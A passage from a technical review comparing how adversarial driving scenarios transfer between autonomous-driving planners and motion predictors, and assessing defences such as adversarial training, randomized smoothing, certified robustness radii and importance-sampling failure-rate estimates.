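On this estimate, failures overlap by more than chance in only two pairs, UniAD with VAD and SparseDrive with DiffusionDrive, by 17 to 21 points in each direction. In the other eight comparisons, one system is no more likely to fail where the other did, and if anything slightly less likely. These overlaps are plausible because DiffusionDrive's nuScenes version builds on SparseDrive, and UniAD and VAD use a similar network to turn camera images into an overhead view. Xu and colleagues ran each system with its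 default evaluation settings, so similar scoring code within a pair could also contribute.

All of this depends on the size of the pool. If it had 300 scenes, VAD's unfiltered rate would be 32 percent and every pair would overlap more than expected by chance. The paper does not include the one row of numbers that would settle this.

Even when two systems fail on many of the same general-purpose scenes, scenes tuned against one may not defeat the other. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tuned scenes separately on SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Searching through rendered video would have taken too much computation, so they copied the planning part of each system and trained a small adapter to feed it the true positions of other traffic, which let them compute gradients. Their cross-test measured how much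 the scenes helped a system in training, not whether they made it crash. Training DiffusionDrive on scenes tuned on it cut its collision rate by 18.3 points, while training it on scenes tuned on SparseDrive cut the rate by 6.7. A scene that mainly helps the system it was built for probably also exploits something fairly particular to that system, even though SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive are the pair whose failures overlap most in Challenger.

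The same researchers checked whether perception errors caused the crashes. In 95.9 percent of DiffusionDrive's collisions on a closed-loop benchmark, the system had detected the other vehicle. They call these planning failures, but the check can't distinguish a bad forecast from a bad plan based on a good forecast. Xu and colleagues found both kinds when they reviewed failures of UniAD and SparseDrive by hand. In one scene, UniAD predicted that a car in the right-hand lane would turn right and didn't yield when the car overtook instead. In others, the forecast was reasonable but the plan was unsafe.

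*Off the Rails* found a similar pattern with altered camera images, with some transfer between planners within one family but almost none between different families.

### Three sets of scenes, three rankings

*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) introduced another generator and tested three of the same systems on its scenes and on those of two earlier generators. RiskStage rebuilds a recorded scene in three dimensions and inserts a new car. It keeps a scene only if the vehicle would crash by driving as it did in the recording, but could have avoided the crash by braking or swerving. Like Challenger, it never queries a driving system during the search.

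The table shows the percentage of each system's three-second plans that collide. Each system uses its publicly released weights. SafeMVDrive is a generator that first constructs a collision and then searches for a way to avoid it.

| Scenes | UniAD | VAD | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 2.46 | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| RiskStage | 19.51 | 20.44 | 18.77 |
| Challenger | 13.82 | 20.19 | 4.18 |
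| SafeMVDrive | 23.07 | 21.18 | 44.79 |

On RiskStage's own scenes the three systems are almost tied. If every scene punishes the recorded behaviour, any system that has learned to drive like the recordings will run into it, and there isn't much left for the architecture to influence. (The true rates on altered scenes may be higher, since 31 of the 150 test scenes are unaltered ones that fill gaps.)

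Of the systems tested on the other two sets, DiffusionDrive does by far the best on Challenger but by far the worst on SafeMVDrive, with more than ten times the collision rate.

The reversal is real in these data, but its cause is unclear. One possible explanation is that DiffusionDrive stays closest to recorded driving. On original traffic, its plans end 1.87 metres from the recorded route, against 2.04 for VAD and 2.12 for UniAD. Challenger guarantees that the recorded route is safe, which would help a system that stays near it, while a set that begins from collisions might hurt such a system. However, the recorded route also ends in a crash in RiskStage's scenes, and DiffusionDrive did slightly better than the others there. The SafeMVDrive result rests on only 31 original scenes, and the look of the generated video could also have contributed.

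Collision rates also depend on how researchers count collisions. At the three-second horizon, Xu and colleagues reported rates of 6.96 percent for UniAD, 9.08 percent for VAD and 3.65 percent for DiffusionDrive. Xie and colleagues, who check for contact ten times per second and give each original scene equal weight, reported 13.82, 20.19 and 4.18 percent on what appear to be the same scenes. Their method roughly doubles the rates for UniAD and VAD but raises DiffusionDrive's only slightly, so VAD's rate goes from two and a half times DiffusionDrive's to almost five times.

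### When the vehicle can react

The experiments described so far in this section are open loop, except for the benchmark behind the detection check. A real vehicle replans several times a second, and in Cao and colleagues' experiment, replanning roughly halved the crashes of a rule-based planner.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) is one of the few studies that runs the same scenarios on two learned planners in closed loop with a proper baseline. In these scenarios, the car ahead brakes. The baseline for each case is the same case generated at the default setting. The study counts a failure when the planner-controlled vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

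| Recorded traffic | Planner | Default setting | Adversarial setting | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 64 cases | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% | +29 |
| nuScenes, 64 cases | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% | +3 |
| CommonRoad, 82 cases | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% | +43 |
| CommonRoad, 82 cases | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% | +20 |

On CommonRoad, the generator starts from Diffusion Planner's own plan, so the scenarios are partly tailored to that planner. They nevertheless added twice as many failures for Flow Planner as for Diffusion Planner. Every planner has to respond the same way when a car brakes hard in front of it, and Flow Planner seems to be worse at this. The GRIP++ and Trajectron++ histories similarly did a lot of harm to FQA. How much of an attack's effect transfers depends a good deal on how weak the target is.

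The results for the two planners also show why testing on one target isn't enough. Someone who had tested the nuScenes scenarios only on Diffusion Planner would have found an increase of 3 points, with an uncertainty range starting at zero, and might have discarded them as harmless.

RiskStage's closed-loop results also suggest that a system with fewer open-loop collisions, which are measured in a frozen scene, does not necessarily drive better in a moving one. Xie and colleagues trained UniAD further on different mixtures of ordinary and adversarial scenes. The version trained wholly on the adversarial set had the fewest open-loop collisions (16.94 percent), but the version trained on a quarter of it drove best in simulation, scoring 0.413 against 0.304 on a scale that combines progress and safety. The simulation covered only ten scenes, so the exact ranking of the mixtures could easily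 change.

### Does a lower forecast error mean better driving?

Nearly all the transfer results for motion predictors were given in metres of forecast error. These would indicate the effect on safety if every extra metre of error made the driving worse by about the same amount. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested how driving depends on the forecast, using ordinary traffic without an attacker.

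The study connected MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, along with a smaller version of each, to two planners in the nuPlan simulator. It also included two predictors that involved no learning. One assumed constant velocity, and the other offered six simple guesses, such as gentle turns and different strengths of braking. An oracle that knew the true future provided the upper limit. The vehicle drove through 50 scenes of 15 seconds each, chosen because it had to interact with another road user, while other traffic replayed its recorded movement.

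The first planner uses only the most likely path for each road user. The second, a contingency planner, prepares separate plans for different possible futures but starts them all the same way, so that it can delay choosing between them. The table gives the prediction error during the drives (minADE over six paths), the share of scenes with a collision, and the simulator's overall driving score, where 1 is best.

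| Predictor | Error (metres) | Single-path planner: collisions | Score | Contingency planner: collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer, small | 0.88 | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR, small | 0.98 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
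| AutoBot, small | 1.18 | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| No learning | 2.93 (one path), 1.52 (six) | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

With the single-path planner, even a perfect forecast led to a collision in six of 50 scenes. The non-learned predictor scored as well as MTR and better than Wayformer, the most accurate of the learned models. With the contingency planner, accuracy helped up to a point. All the learned predictors beat the simple guesses on the overall score, but their ranking had little to do with their prediction error. The small version of MTR scored best, although it had 86 percent fewer parameters than the full version.

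Each collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points, so the difference between 2 and 8 percent is three crashes, too few to show that the small MTR is safer than the large one. The results are better evidence that differences of 10 or 20 centimetres in forecast error don't reliably matter, which agrees with the weak correlations that Da and colleagues found for the same three predictors with another planner.

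AutoBot's poor scores with the single-path planner seem to come from unstable forecasts rather than inaccurate ones. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far the end of each forecast moves from one cycle to the next, relative to speed. The value was 5.46 for AutoBot, 3.18 for Wayformer, 2.61 for MTR and about 1 for the simple predictors. If the most likely path keeps jumping between two manoeuvres, the planner keeps changing course and the vehicle jerks. An attack might exploit this by making a forecast alternate between two lanes, and ADE would be no higher than for a steady error of the same average size.

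With the contingency planner, driving did not deteriorate until the forecast error reached about 1.3 metres. That threshold is not a safety margin against attacks, because an attacker chooses the car and the direction of the error, while ordinary errors point in all directions and many concern cars that don't affect the driving. The fake lane change attack on GRIP++ succeeded with a sideways error of 1.27 metres.

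If a planner fails only when prediction error exceeds some threshold, transfer measured in metres can be very different from transfer measured in failures. Suppose a planner can handle errors of up to 1.3 metres. An attack built against its own predictor adds 3.0 metres of error, and a scenario borrowed from another predictor adds 0.6, so transfer in metres is 20 percent. If the predictor's error without an attack is 0.9 metres, the borrowed scenario raises it to 1.5 and the planner fails, as it does under the predictor's own attack. If the error without an attack is 0.5 metres, the borrowed scenario raises it to only 1.1 and the planner does not fail. Transfer in failures is therefore 100 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

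Histories tuned on GRIP++ did only about a tenth as much harm to Trajectron++ as histories tuned on Trajectron++ itself. Whether an effect that small is harmless depends on the planner and on where the vehicle is, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run a planner on the transferred histories. No experiment on transfer between motion predictors appears to have connected the target predictor to a planner and counted crashes in closed loop.

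AdvSim comes closest to measuring both, since its supplement repeats the transfer test in metres, although it measures how far the vehicle's own plan is from the human's route after five seconds, not the error of a forecast. Scenarios tuned on P3 increased this distance for PLT by only 0.13 metres over ordinary scenes, which is 6 percent of the 2.22 metres added by scenarios tuned on PLT itself. The same P3 scenarios raised PLT's collision rate by 52 percent as much as PLT's own scenarios did. Scenarios tuned on NMP brought IL's plans 0.33 metres closer to the human's route but raised IL's collision rate by 4.5 percentage points.

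## Defences and guarantees across architectures

The usual remedy for a system that fails adversarial scenarios is to retrain it on them (adversarial training). Several groups have shown that this helps against the attack used in training, but very few have then tested the retrained system on scenarios tuned against a different system. Other work proves a limit on the harm that any sufficiently small change to a scenario can do, whatever attack produced it.

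### Retraining P3 and PLT

Wang and colleagues retrained P3, one of the four driving systems in AdvSim, on scenarios tuned against it. They used the human driver's recorded route as the training target, which works because every AdvSim scenario leaves that route clear. P3's collision rate fell from 32.0 to 17.7 percent on adversarial scenes and from 8.5 to 7.3 percent on ordinary ones.

Retraining P3 on difficult recorded scenes alone lowered the adversarial collision rate to 21.1 percent, so the adversarial scenarios account for only 3.4 points of the 14.3-point reduction.

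The supplement also gives collision rates for retrained versions of P3 and PLT on scenarios tuned against each of the four original systems, in percent:

| Scenarios tuned on | PLT, before → after | P3, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IL | 9.5 → 7.3 | 6.8 → 5.3 |
| NMP | 14.5 → 12.9 | 14.0 → 11.6 |
| PLT | 31.6 → 14.3 | 13.1 → 10.8 |
| P3 | 22.2 → 15.1 | 32.0 → 17.7 |

Every collision rate fell, but in most cases by much less on scenarios tuned on a different model. Part of the improvement comes from better driving in general. P3's collisions above its rate on ordinary scenes fell by more than half on scenarios tuned on P3, and by a little under a quarter on those tuned on NMP or PLT. With 409 test scenes, P3's gains on the NMP and PLT scenarios amount to between six and ten scenes for each of those models, so they are not very certain.

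The figure of 17.7 percent measures transfer from the original P3 to the retrained one, because Wang and colleagues generated the test scenarios before retraining and report no new search against the retrained version. A fresh attack would probably produce more crashes. PLT's results support this, since scenarios generated against P3 are slightly more dangerous for the retrained PLT than those tuned on the original PLT.

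### What the 54 percent in AdvDO measures

Cao and colleagues state that adversarial training with AdvDO made AgentFormer with a map 54 percent more robust. AdvDO's stronger variant had raised the predictor's average displacement error (ADE) by 1.56 metres, and training removed 0.85 metres, or 54 percent, of that increase. The total error under attack fell by only a quarter, from 3.39 to 2.54 metres.

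They also trained a version on the older search by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, whose paths are less realistic, and tested all versions on both attacks:

| Trained on | ADE under older search (m) | ADE under AdvDO (m) | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate under AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 2.34 | 3.39 | 28.2% | 44.0% |
| Older search | 2.72 | 2.81 | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| AdvDO | 2.42 | 2.54 | 35.1% | 36.4% |

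Training on the older search did worse in every column, and Cao and colleagues suggest that its unrealistic paths are to blame. That may be right, but only about a tenth of those paths broke the limit on curvature, and the result could also be due to AdvDO being the stronger attack.

The miss rates on ordinary traffic are more worrying. After training on AdvDO, the predictor now misses nearly as often on ordinary traffic as it does under attack, so the attack adds hardly any misses. Both retrained versions also have a higher ADE under the older search than the original predictor. In this experiment, protection against one attack did not carry over to another attack on the same network, let alone to scenarios from a different architecture.

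### Better training, and attacks of another kind

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method that does much better. It trains AgentFormer on a mixture of attacked histories, clean histories and extra drivable paths. Training also penalises the network if an attack changes its internal summary of the scene too much. When an attack could move each position by up to half a metre, training this way reduced the error from 5.09 to 2.73 metres. When the limit was one metre, the error fell from 8.57 to 2.86 metres. Error on clean histories rose by 3 to 5 percent.

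The same defence also reduced error under the older search, which was not used in its training. At the one-metre limit, that search produced an error of 3.34 metres in the undefended AgentFormer and 2.21 metres in the defended one. A combination of earlier defences, which smoothed the training histories and added attacked ones, gave an error of 3.44 metres, worse than no defence.

Part of the improvement comes from using an effective attack during training. AgentFormer draws random numbers to produce its different paths, and gradients that pass through those draws guide the attack search poorly, so a predictor can look robust simply because the search keeps failing. Cao, Xu and colleagues replace the random draws with their most likely value while they build the attack. Scenarios borrowed from another predictor could help check for this problem. If a borrowed scenario does more harm than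 an attack built against the tested predictor itself, that attack is probably too weak to provide much evidence of robustness.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2023, tested a different kind of carry-over. They start from LaneGCN's scene-reading network and split its internal summary into parts with a meaning. One part represents whether the car goes left, right or straight on, another the time gap to the car in front, and the rest has no assigned meaning. During training, the network must get these parts right under attack as well as the final path. The researchers then trained on one type of attack and tested on all three. The table gives errors in metres on Argoverse, with each attack scored on the error it aims for:

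| Trained against | Attack on ADE | Sideways attack | Lengthwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.16 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Attack on ADE | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Sideways attack | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
| Lengthwise attack | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

Training against one type of attack also gave some protection against the other in every case, but the amount varied. Training against sideways attacks left two thirds of the error from lengthwise attacks. Surprisingly, training against lengthwise attacks protected against sideways attacks better than training against sideways attacks did. The defence also reduced accuracy on clean data, with average displacement error (ADE) rising by 5 percent on ApolloScape, 22 percent on Argoverse and 52 percent on Argoverse 2.

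Both studies vary the attack but keep the same network, and neither uses scenarios built against another predictor. The small AdvSim table therefore remains the main direct evidence on whether a defence still works when the source model changes.

### Averaging over noisy histories

Randomized smoothing leaves the predictor as it is and changes how the vehicle uses it:

1. Make N copies of the observed history.
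2. Add independent random noise to each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Run the predictor on every copy.
4. Average the N forecasts, or take their median at each future step.

Written as a formula, with f for the predictor, x for the history and ε for the noise, the smoothed forecast is

g(x) = [f(x + ε1) + f(x + ε2) + … + f(x + εN)] / N

The noise is meant to blur the precise pattern of small shifts that an attack depends on. Suppose a predictor forecasts a lane change, 3.5 metres to the left, whenever a car has drifted more than 15 centimetres, and a straight path otherwise. Increasing the drift from 10 to 16 centimetres then moves the forecast by 3.5 metres. With noise of 25 centimetres added to the drift, 42 percent of the noisy copies cross the threshold when the drift is 10 centimetres and 52 percent when it is 16, so the average forecast moves by only 0.33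 metres. However, both average forecasts lie near the lane line, where the car is least likely to go.

Smoothing does not change the forecasts of a predictor that extends the latest movement in a straight line, because the errors from the added noise cancel out in the average. If predictors share a weakness because they all extrapolate from the last few positions, smoothing will not fix it. Smoothing helps when a predictor's forecast jumps or abruptly changes slope as the input varies.

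Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing with 20 copies on Trajectron++ and ADAPT, using the simulator left turns in the L-GAP dataset and the German roundabouts in rounD. One version adds noise to the positions. The other adds it to acceleration and steering, so that each noisy copy is still a path a car could drive. The table shows the setting that worked most consistently for each predictor, with noise equivalent to 25 centimetres and no retraining. Each cell gives ADE in metres, first without smoothing and then with it.

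| Predictor and noise | Traffic | Clean | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, positions | L-GAP | 0.473 → 0.471 | 0.663 → 0.637 | 2.057 → 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, positions | rounD | 0.116 → 0.341 | 4.989 → 1.405 | 6.335 → 2.708 |
| ADAPT, controls | L-GAP | 1.169 → 1.164 | 1.867 → 1.509 | 2.952 → 1.428 |
| ADAPT, controls | rounD | 0.537 → 0.494 | 0.655 → 0.541 | 0.747 → 0.569 |

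Clean accuracy is preserved in three of the four rows. On the roundabouts, Trajectron++'s clean error triples, and it is at least 0.30 metres under every smoothing setting.

The large gain in that same row is less impressive than it looks, because much of the error there may come from how the attack processes every path. Between the 0.25-metre and one-metre attacks, Trajectron++'s error grows by 1.35 metres without smoothing and by 1.30 metres with it. On L-GAP, smoothing also barely changes the growth for Trajectron++, but removes it entirely for ADAPT. Perhaps Trajectron++ responds to these attacks roughly in proportion to their size, in which case averaging has little to remove.

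Noise that suits one architecture can harm another. On the roundabouts, position noise of 25 centimetres nearly tripled ADAPT's clean error, to 1.50 metres, and made its error under attack higher than with no defence. Strong control noise doubled Trajectron++'s error under the smallest attack on the roundabouts, to 10.6 metres. But when Schumann and colleagues also trained Trajectron++ with weak control noise, its clean error was 0.38 metres, rising to 0.49 under the smallest attack and 1.10 under the largest.

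The reported results include no attack built against the smoothed average itself, so they may overstate how well the defence works. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could add the same noise during the search and look for changes that still work.

### Bounds that hold for any small change

Smoothing also provides a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's skill. The noise puts a mathematical limit on how quickly the smoothed forecast can change as the input changes. This limit applies to every input change of a given size, whether it was tuned on GRIP++, tuned on an unpublished model, or caused by a tracking error.

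Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, apply this to pedestrian predictors. They take the median of the noisy forecasts, separately for each coordinate at each future step. If the total change to the history is at most R, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy forecasts:

lower percentile = Φ(−R/σ), upper percentile = Φ(R/σ)

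Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2, the percentiles are the 31st and the 69th. No change of up to 10 centimetres can push the median outside the values at those two percentiles of the noisy forecasts. For a straight-line predictor that uses the last two positions, the bound on the average sideways deviation is 0.57 metres, which is exactly the deviation that the worst such change can cause.

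Total change here means the square root of the sum of all the squared shifts. A total change of ten centimetres could be one position shifted by ten centimetres, or nine positions each shifted by about 3.3 centimetres.

Even this small allowance produces wide bounds. The table gives final errors in metres over a 4.8-second forecast, and the last column is the largest error the bounds permit:

| Predictor | Original | Smoothed | Worst case within bounds |
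|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate predictor is not necessarily the most robust, since EqMotion ranks first of three predictors on clean data and last in the worst case. But the three worst-case errors are within seven centimetres of each other and depend on the chosen noise. When the noise is set so that all three predictors have a final error of 1.21 metres, D-Pool ranks last, because the half-width of its bounds is about 1.1 metres, compared with about 0.77 for AutoBot and EqMotion.

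The published algorithm also falls slightly short of a guarantee, because the theorem applies to the true percentiles and the algorithm estimates them from 100 noisy copies without allowing for sampling error. Using so few copies keeps the time for a smoothed forecast under a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for a moving vehicle.

### TrajRS and the certified radius

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reverses the calculation. It fixes the largest acceptable forecast error and computes the certified radius, which is how far the history can change before the guarantee no longer holds.

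The method starts from a recorded scene whose true future is known. It needs a safety threshold s, for example an ADE of 2 metres. It adds noise to the histories many times, runs the predictor on each noisy copy, and counts a copy as safe if the forecast error is at most s. From the count it derives a cautious lower estimate p of the probability that a noisy copy is safe, at a confidence level of 99.9 percent in the experiments. If p is above one half, the radius is

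R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.3 metres, a p of 0.6 gives a radius of 8 centimetres and a p of 0.9 gives 38.

The method guarantees that, for every change to the histories whose total size is at most R, a noisy copy of the changed scene is still safe with a probability of at least one half. This guarantee covers the vote among noisy forecasts, but it does not strictly cover the single path that the method returns as its representative, and it does not apply to the original predictor without smoothing. All the pedestrians in the scene share the allowance R, because the proof treats their histories as one long list of numbers.

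"Safe" has two versions. In the lenient one, the best of 20 predicted paths must be within s, so the predictor may give a wrong path the highest weight and still pass. In the strict one, practically all the paths must be within s (the test requires 99 percent). For the strict version, the radii published in metres come from a single pedestrian in a scene outside a hotel, with σ at 0.3 metres (a second example, from drone footage, is measured in pixels):

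| Smoothed predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The repeated 0.73 is the largest radius this test can certify. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies are safe, they only establish that p is at least about 0.992, for which the formula gives 0.73 metres. Trajectron++ and MID may have larger radii, so the table cannot rank the two. It does suggest that architecture matters a good deal for this pedestrian, because AgentFormer and MemoNet get no certificate at 2 metres.

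These radii are modest. Spread evenly over the eight observed positions, a radius of 0.73 metres allows a shift of 26 centimetres at each position, and a radius of 0.17 metres allows 6 centimetres. The attacks on cars by Zhang, Hu and colleagues could move every position by a metre, which over eight positions would be a total of 2.8 metres. The pedestrian attacks by Saadatnejad and colleagues were much smaller. An even shift of 4 centimetres per position adds up to 0.11 metres, which is inside every radius in the table.

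The thresholds allow large errors, though. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb, but they cross the road at 1.3 metres per second. The ADE over the 4.8-second forecast is about 3.4 metres. This forecast counts as safe when s is 4 or 5 metres, the values at which AgentFormer and MemoNet get their largest radii.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also find that smoothing does little harm to accuracy, at least for some predictors. With noise of one metre, Trajectron++'s error fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26 metres, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres. These errors are measured on the best of 20 predicted paths, and noise spreads the paths out, which makes it easier for one of them to land near the truth. A planner that has to act on the most likely path might lose more accuracy.

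### Outside the radius

Both certification studies cover only pedestrians, and neither tests a predictor that uses a lane map. The mathematics would also apply to cars, but cars move faster, so the useful noise levels and radii could be quite different.

The certificates also cover every small change, including zigzags that nobody could walk or drive. A predictor may well withstand realistic changes larger than its radius, so a small radius is weak evidence that the predictor is fragile.

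The guarantee covers only changes to observed past positions within a set radius in metres. It does not cover changes to the map that introduce curves the predictor has never seen, such as the bent roads in Bahari and colleagues' earlier study. It also does not cover a new car placed in the scene or a driver who approaches in a recognisably different way.

The TrajRS certificate also assumes that the future stays as recorded, because it measures safety as the forecast's distance from the recorded path. In the false negative collisions built by Schumann and colleagues, the attacking car's past positions shift by 5 to 7 centimetres on average, and then the car drives into the vehicle's path. A forecast that stays close to the original one would satisfy the certificate but fail to predict the collision, as the attacker intends.

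## What borrowed scenarios can tell a safety assessor

A certified radius covers only small changes to past positions, so an assessor who has to approve a whole vehicle still relies mostly on tests. The assessor may run a set of scenarios to find faults, to rank several vehicles, or to estimate how often one vehicle will fail on the road. Scenarios tuned on another predictor are useful for finding faults, but they can easily produce a misleading ranking, and they can't provide a failure rate by themselves.

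### Finding faults

Suppose a vehicle brakes hard because the car beside it swayed by 20 centimetres. If a real car could move that way, and a careful driver would have carried on, the vehicle has a fault, whichever model the sway was built against. The assessor also does not need the comparison with random sways that most transfer experiments lack, because if random sways cause the same braking, the fault is more common. The assessor should check that a safe response existed and run the unaltered scene, since a vehicle that also fails there has a different problem.

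A pass is much weaker evidence. Suppose the assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that swaying cars can or can't easily mislead the vehicle, and that a vehicle without this weakness always passes. Let t be the chance that the borrowed library exposes the weakness if it exists. Then

probability of the weakness after a pass = (1 − t) / (2 − t)

A pass lowers the probability from 50 percent to 9 percent if t is 0.9, but only to 47 percent if t is 0.1. In the transfer experiments, which are the best available evidence on t, the share of harm that carried over ranged from almost none to almost all. An assessor who knows nothing about the vehicle's predictor can't tell where in that range t falls.

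Adding scenarios from the same source helps less than adding independent ones. If each of 1,000 scenarios had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the weakness, a vehicle that had it would almost never pass them all. But scenarios tuned on GRIP++ all exploit patterns in how GRIP++ predicts motion, so a vehicle whose predictor doesn't share those patterns may pass all 1,000 and still have the weakness.

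### Ranking vehicles

If a regulator compares several vehicles on scenarios tuned against one of them, only that vehicle faces scenarios designed to make it fail, which can reverse the ranking. In AdvSim's table, P3 crashed much less often than PLT on scenarios tuned on PLT, but more often than PLT on scenarios tuned on P3. Keeping only the scenes in which one system failed has a similar effect. Among the Challenger scenes in which UniAD collided, its failure rate is 100 percent by construction.

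The bias also affects vehicles whose predictors resemble the one the scenarios were built against. AdvDO's scenarios transferred well between predictors with the same backbone, so a manufacturer that builds on a popular open-source predictor may face a harder test than one that uses an unusual design.

Scenarios built against a predictor outside the comparison still don't establish which of the compared predictors is harder to mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Trajectron++ withstood histories tuned on GRIP++ far better than FQA did, but FQA had the lower error when each faced an attack built against it. The borrowed histories measured only how well each predictor withstands inputs that exploit GRIP++'s weaknesses, which is narrower than how well it withstands an attacker.

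### Estimating how often a vehicle fails

The share of adversarial scenarios that a vehicle fails is not its failure rate on the road, because the generator has deliberately made dangerous scenes common. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = [F(x1) × p(x1)/q(x1) + … + F(xn) × p(xn)/q(xn)] / n

Here F(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in scene x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the scene's probability in natural traffic, and q(x) is the probability that the generator draws it. If a scene makes up one in 1,000 natural scenes but half of those the generator draws, each failure in it counts as 0.002 of a failure.

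Estimating a failure rate from a set of scenarios requires knowing how likely the search was to draw each scenario and how often it occurs in real traffic. A gradient search that returns the single most harmful way for a driver to sway doesn't draw scenarios with a known probability, and nobody knows how often drivers sway in exactly that way. A library of such scenarios therefore can't provide a failure rate, however large it is.

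The formula also works only if q is above zero for every natural scene in which the vehicle fails. In an invented example, a vehicle fails in 4 of every 10,000 natural scenes. The source model fails in one of those four and in one other scene per 10,000, which the vehicle handles well.

A generator tuned on the source draws only the two kinds of scene that defeat the source. Half of its scenes defeat the vehicle, and each of those failures has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate. The estimate would still look precise, because after 1,000 tests its 90 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.95 to 1.05 in 10,000.

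Replacing a tenth of the draws with natural traffic removes the bias, because every natural scene can now occur. But a failure that the source doesn't share appears only about once in 33,000 draws, with a weight of 10 when it does. If 100 assessors each ran 1,000 tests, about 97 would see no such failure and would still report 1 in 10,000. The other three would report about 101 in 10,000. These estimates average to the correct rate of 4 in 10,000, although none of them is close to it.

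The table compares four ways of sampling scenes in this example. The last column shows how many tests it should take for the 90 percent confidence interval to narrow to 30 percent of the average estimate on either side, a common stopping point in this research.

| Scenes drawn from | Average estimate, per 10,000 | Failure not shared by the source appears | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic only | 4 | once in 3,300 draws | 75,000 |
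| Tuned generator only | 1 | never | 30 |
| 90% tuned, 10% natural | 4 | once in 33,000 draws | 564,000 |
| 50% tuned, 50% natural | 4 | once in 6,700 draws | 113,000 |

Both mixtures take longer than natural traffic alone, because three quarters of the failures are in scenarios the tuned generator doesn't draw. The assessor wouldn't notice, since the confidence interval reflects only the failures found so far. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) describes the same danger, "undiagnosed under-estimation", in other methods for estimating rare events.

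### Accelerated testing

Researchers have used importance sampling to test simulated vehicles, and even a real one, with far better results than the invented example would suggest. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built a simulated highway on which most cars drive naturally most of the time. They took the natural frequencies from more than 180 million data points recorded on real highways. Once a second, the simulation computes for every nearby car

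danger of a manoeuvre = how often drivers make it × how likely it is to cause a crash

The car with the highest total danger then drives naturally with probability ε. Otherwise, the simulation picks its manoeuvre with probability proportional to that manoeuvre's danger. This changed fewer than 2 percent of the manoeuvres around the tested vehicle.

The likelihood of a crash depends on how the tested vehicle drives, which the researchers treat as unknown. They therefore compute that likelihood with a surrogate built from standard car-following and lane-changing formulas, so the test is borrowed, just as a scenario tuned on GRIP++ is.

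Feng and colleagues tested one vehicle that used the same kind of formulas as the surrogate and another that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. In both cases the estimated accident rate matched the rate in natural traffic, with about 500 times fewer tests for the first vehicle and 6,000 times fewer for the second. The second vehicle's difference from the surrogate therefore did not reduce the accuracy of the estimate or the savings in tests. Using too little natural traffic did increase the number of tests needed. In repeated runs, the learned vehicle needed about 9,400 tests on average with ε at 0.1, but 2,300 with ε at 0.3. Feng and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a robust choice.

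In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how often the most dangerous car should attack. Their main test vehicle crashed about once in 300 tests in this environment and once in 6 million in natural traffic, and weighting the test results brought the two rates into agreement. They then tested a second vehicle model without adjusting the environment. The estimate was still accurate and took about a thousandth of the tests needed in natural traffic.

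The number of crashes a generator causes can be a misleading measure of its quality. In that study, a variant that learned from its own latest behaviour produced more and more crashes during training, yet it underestimated the crash rate.

The researchers also drove a real car among simulated traffic on two test tracks, and reached the usual precision after 156 and 117 tests. Reaching it with natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, so they had no practical way to check these estimates as they had checked the simulated ones.

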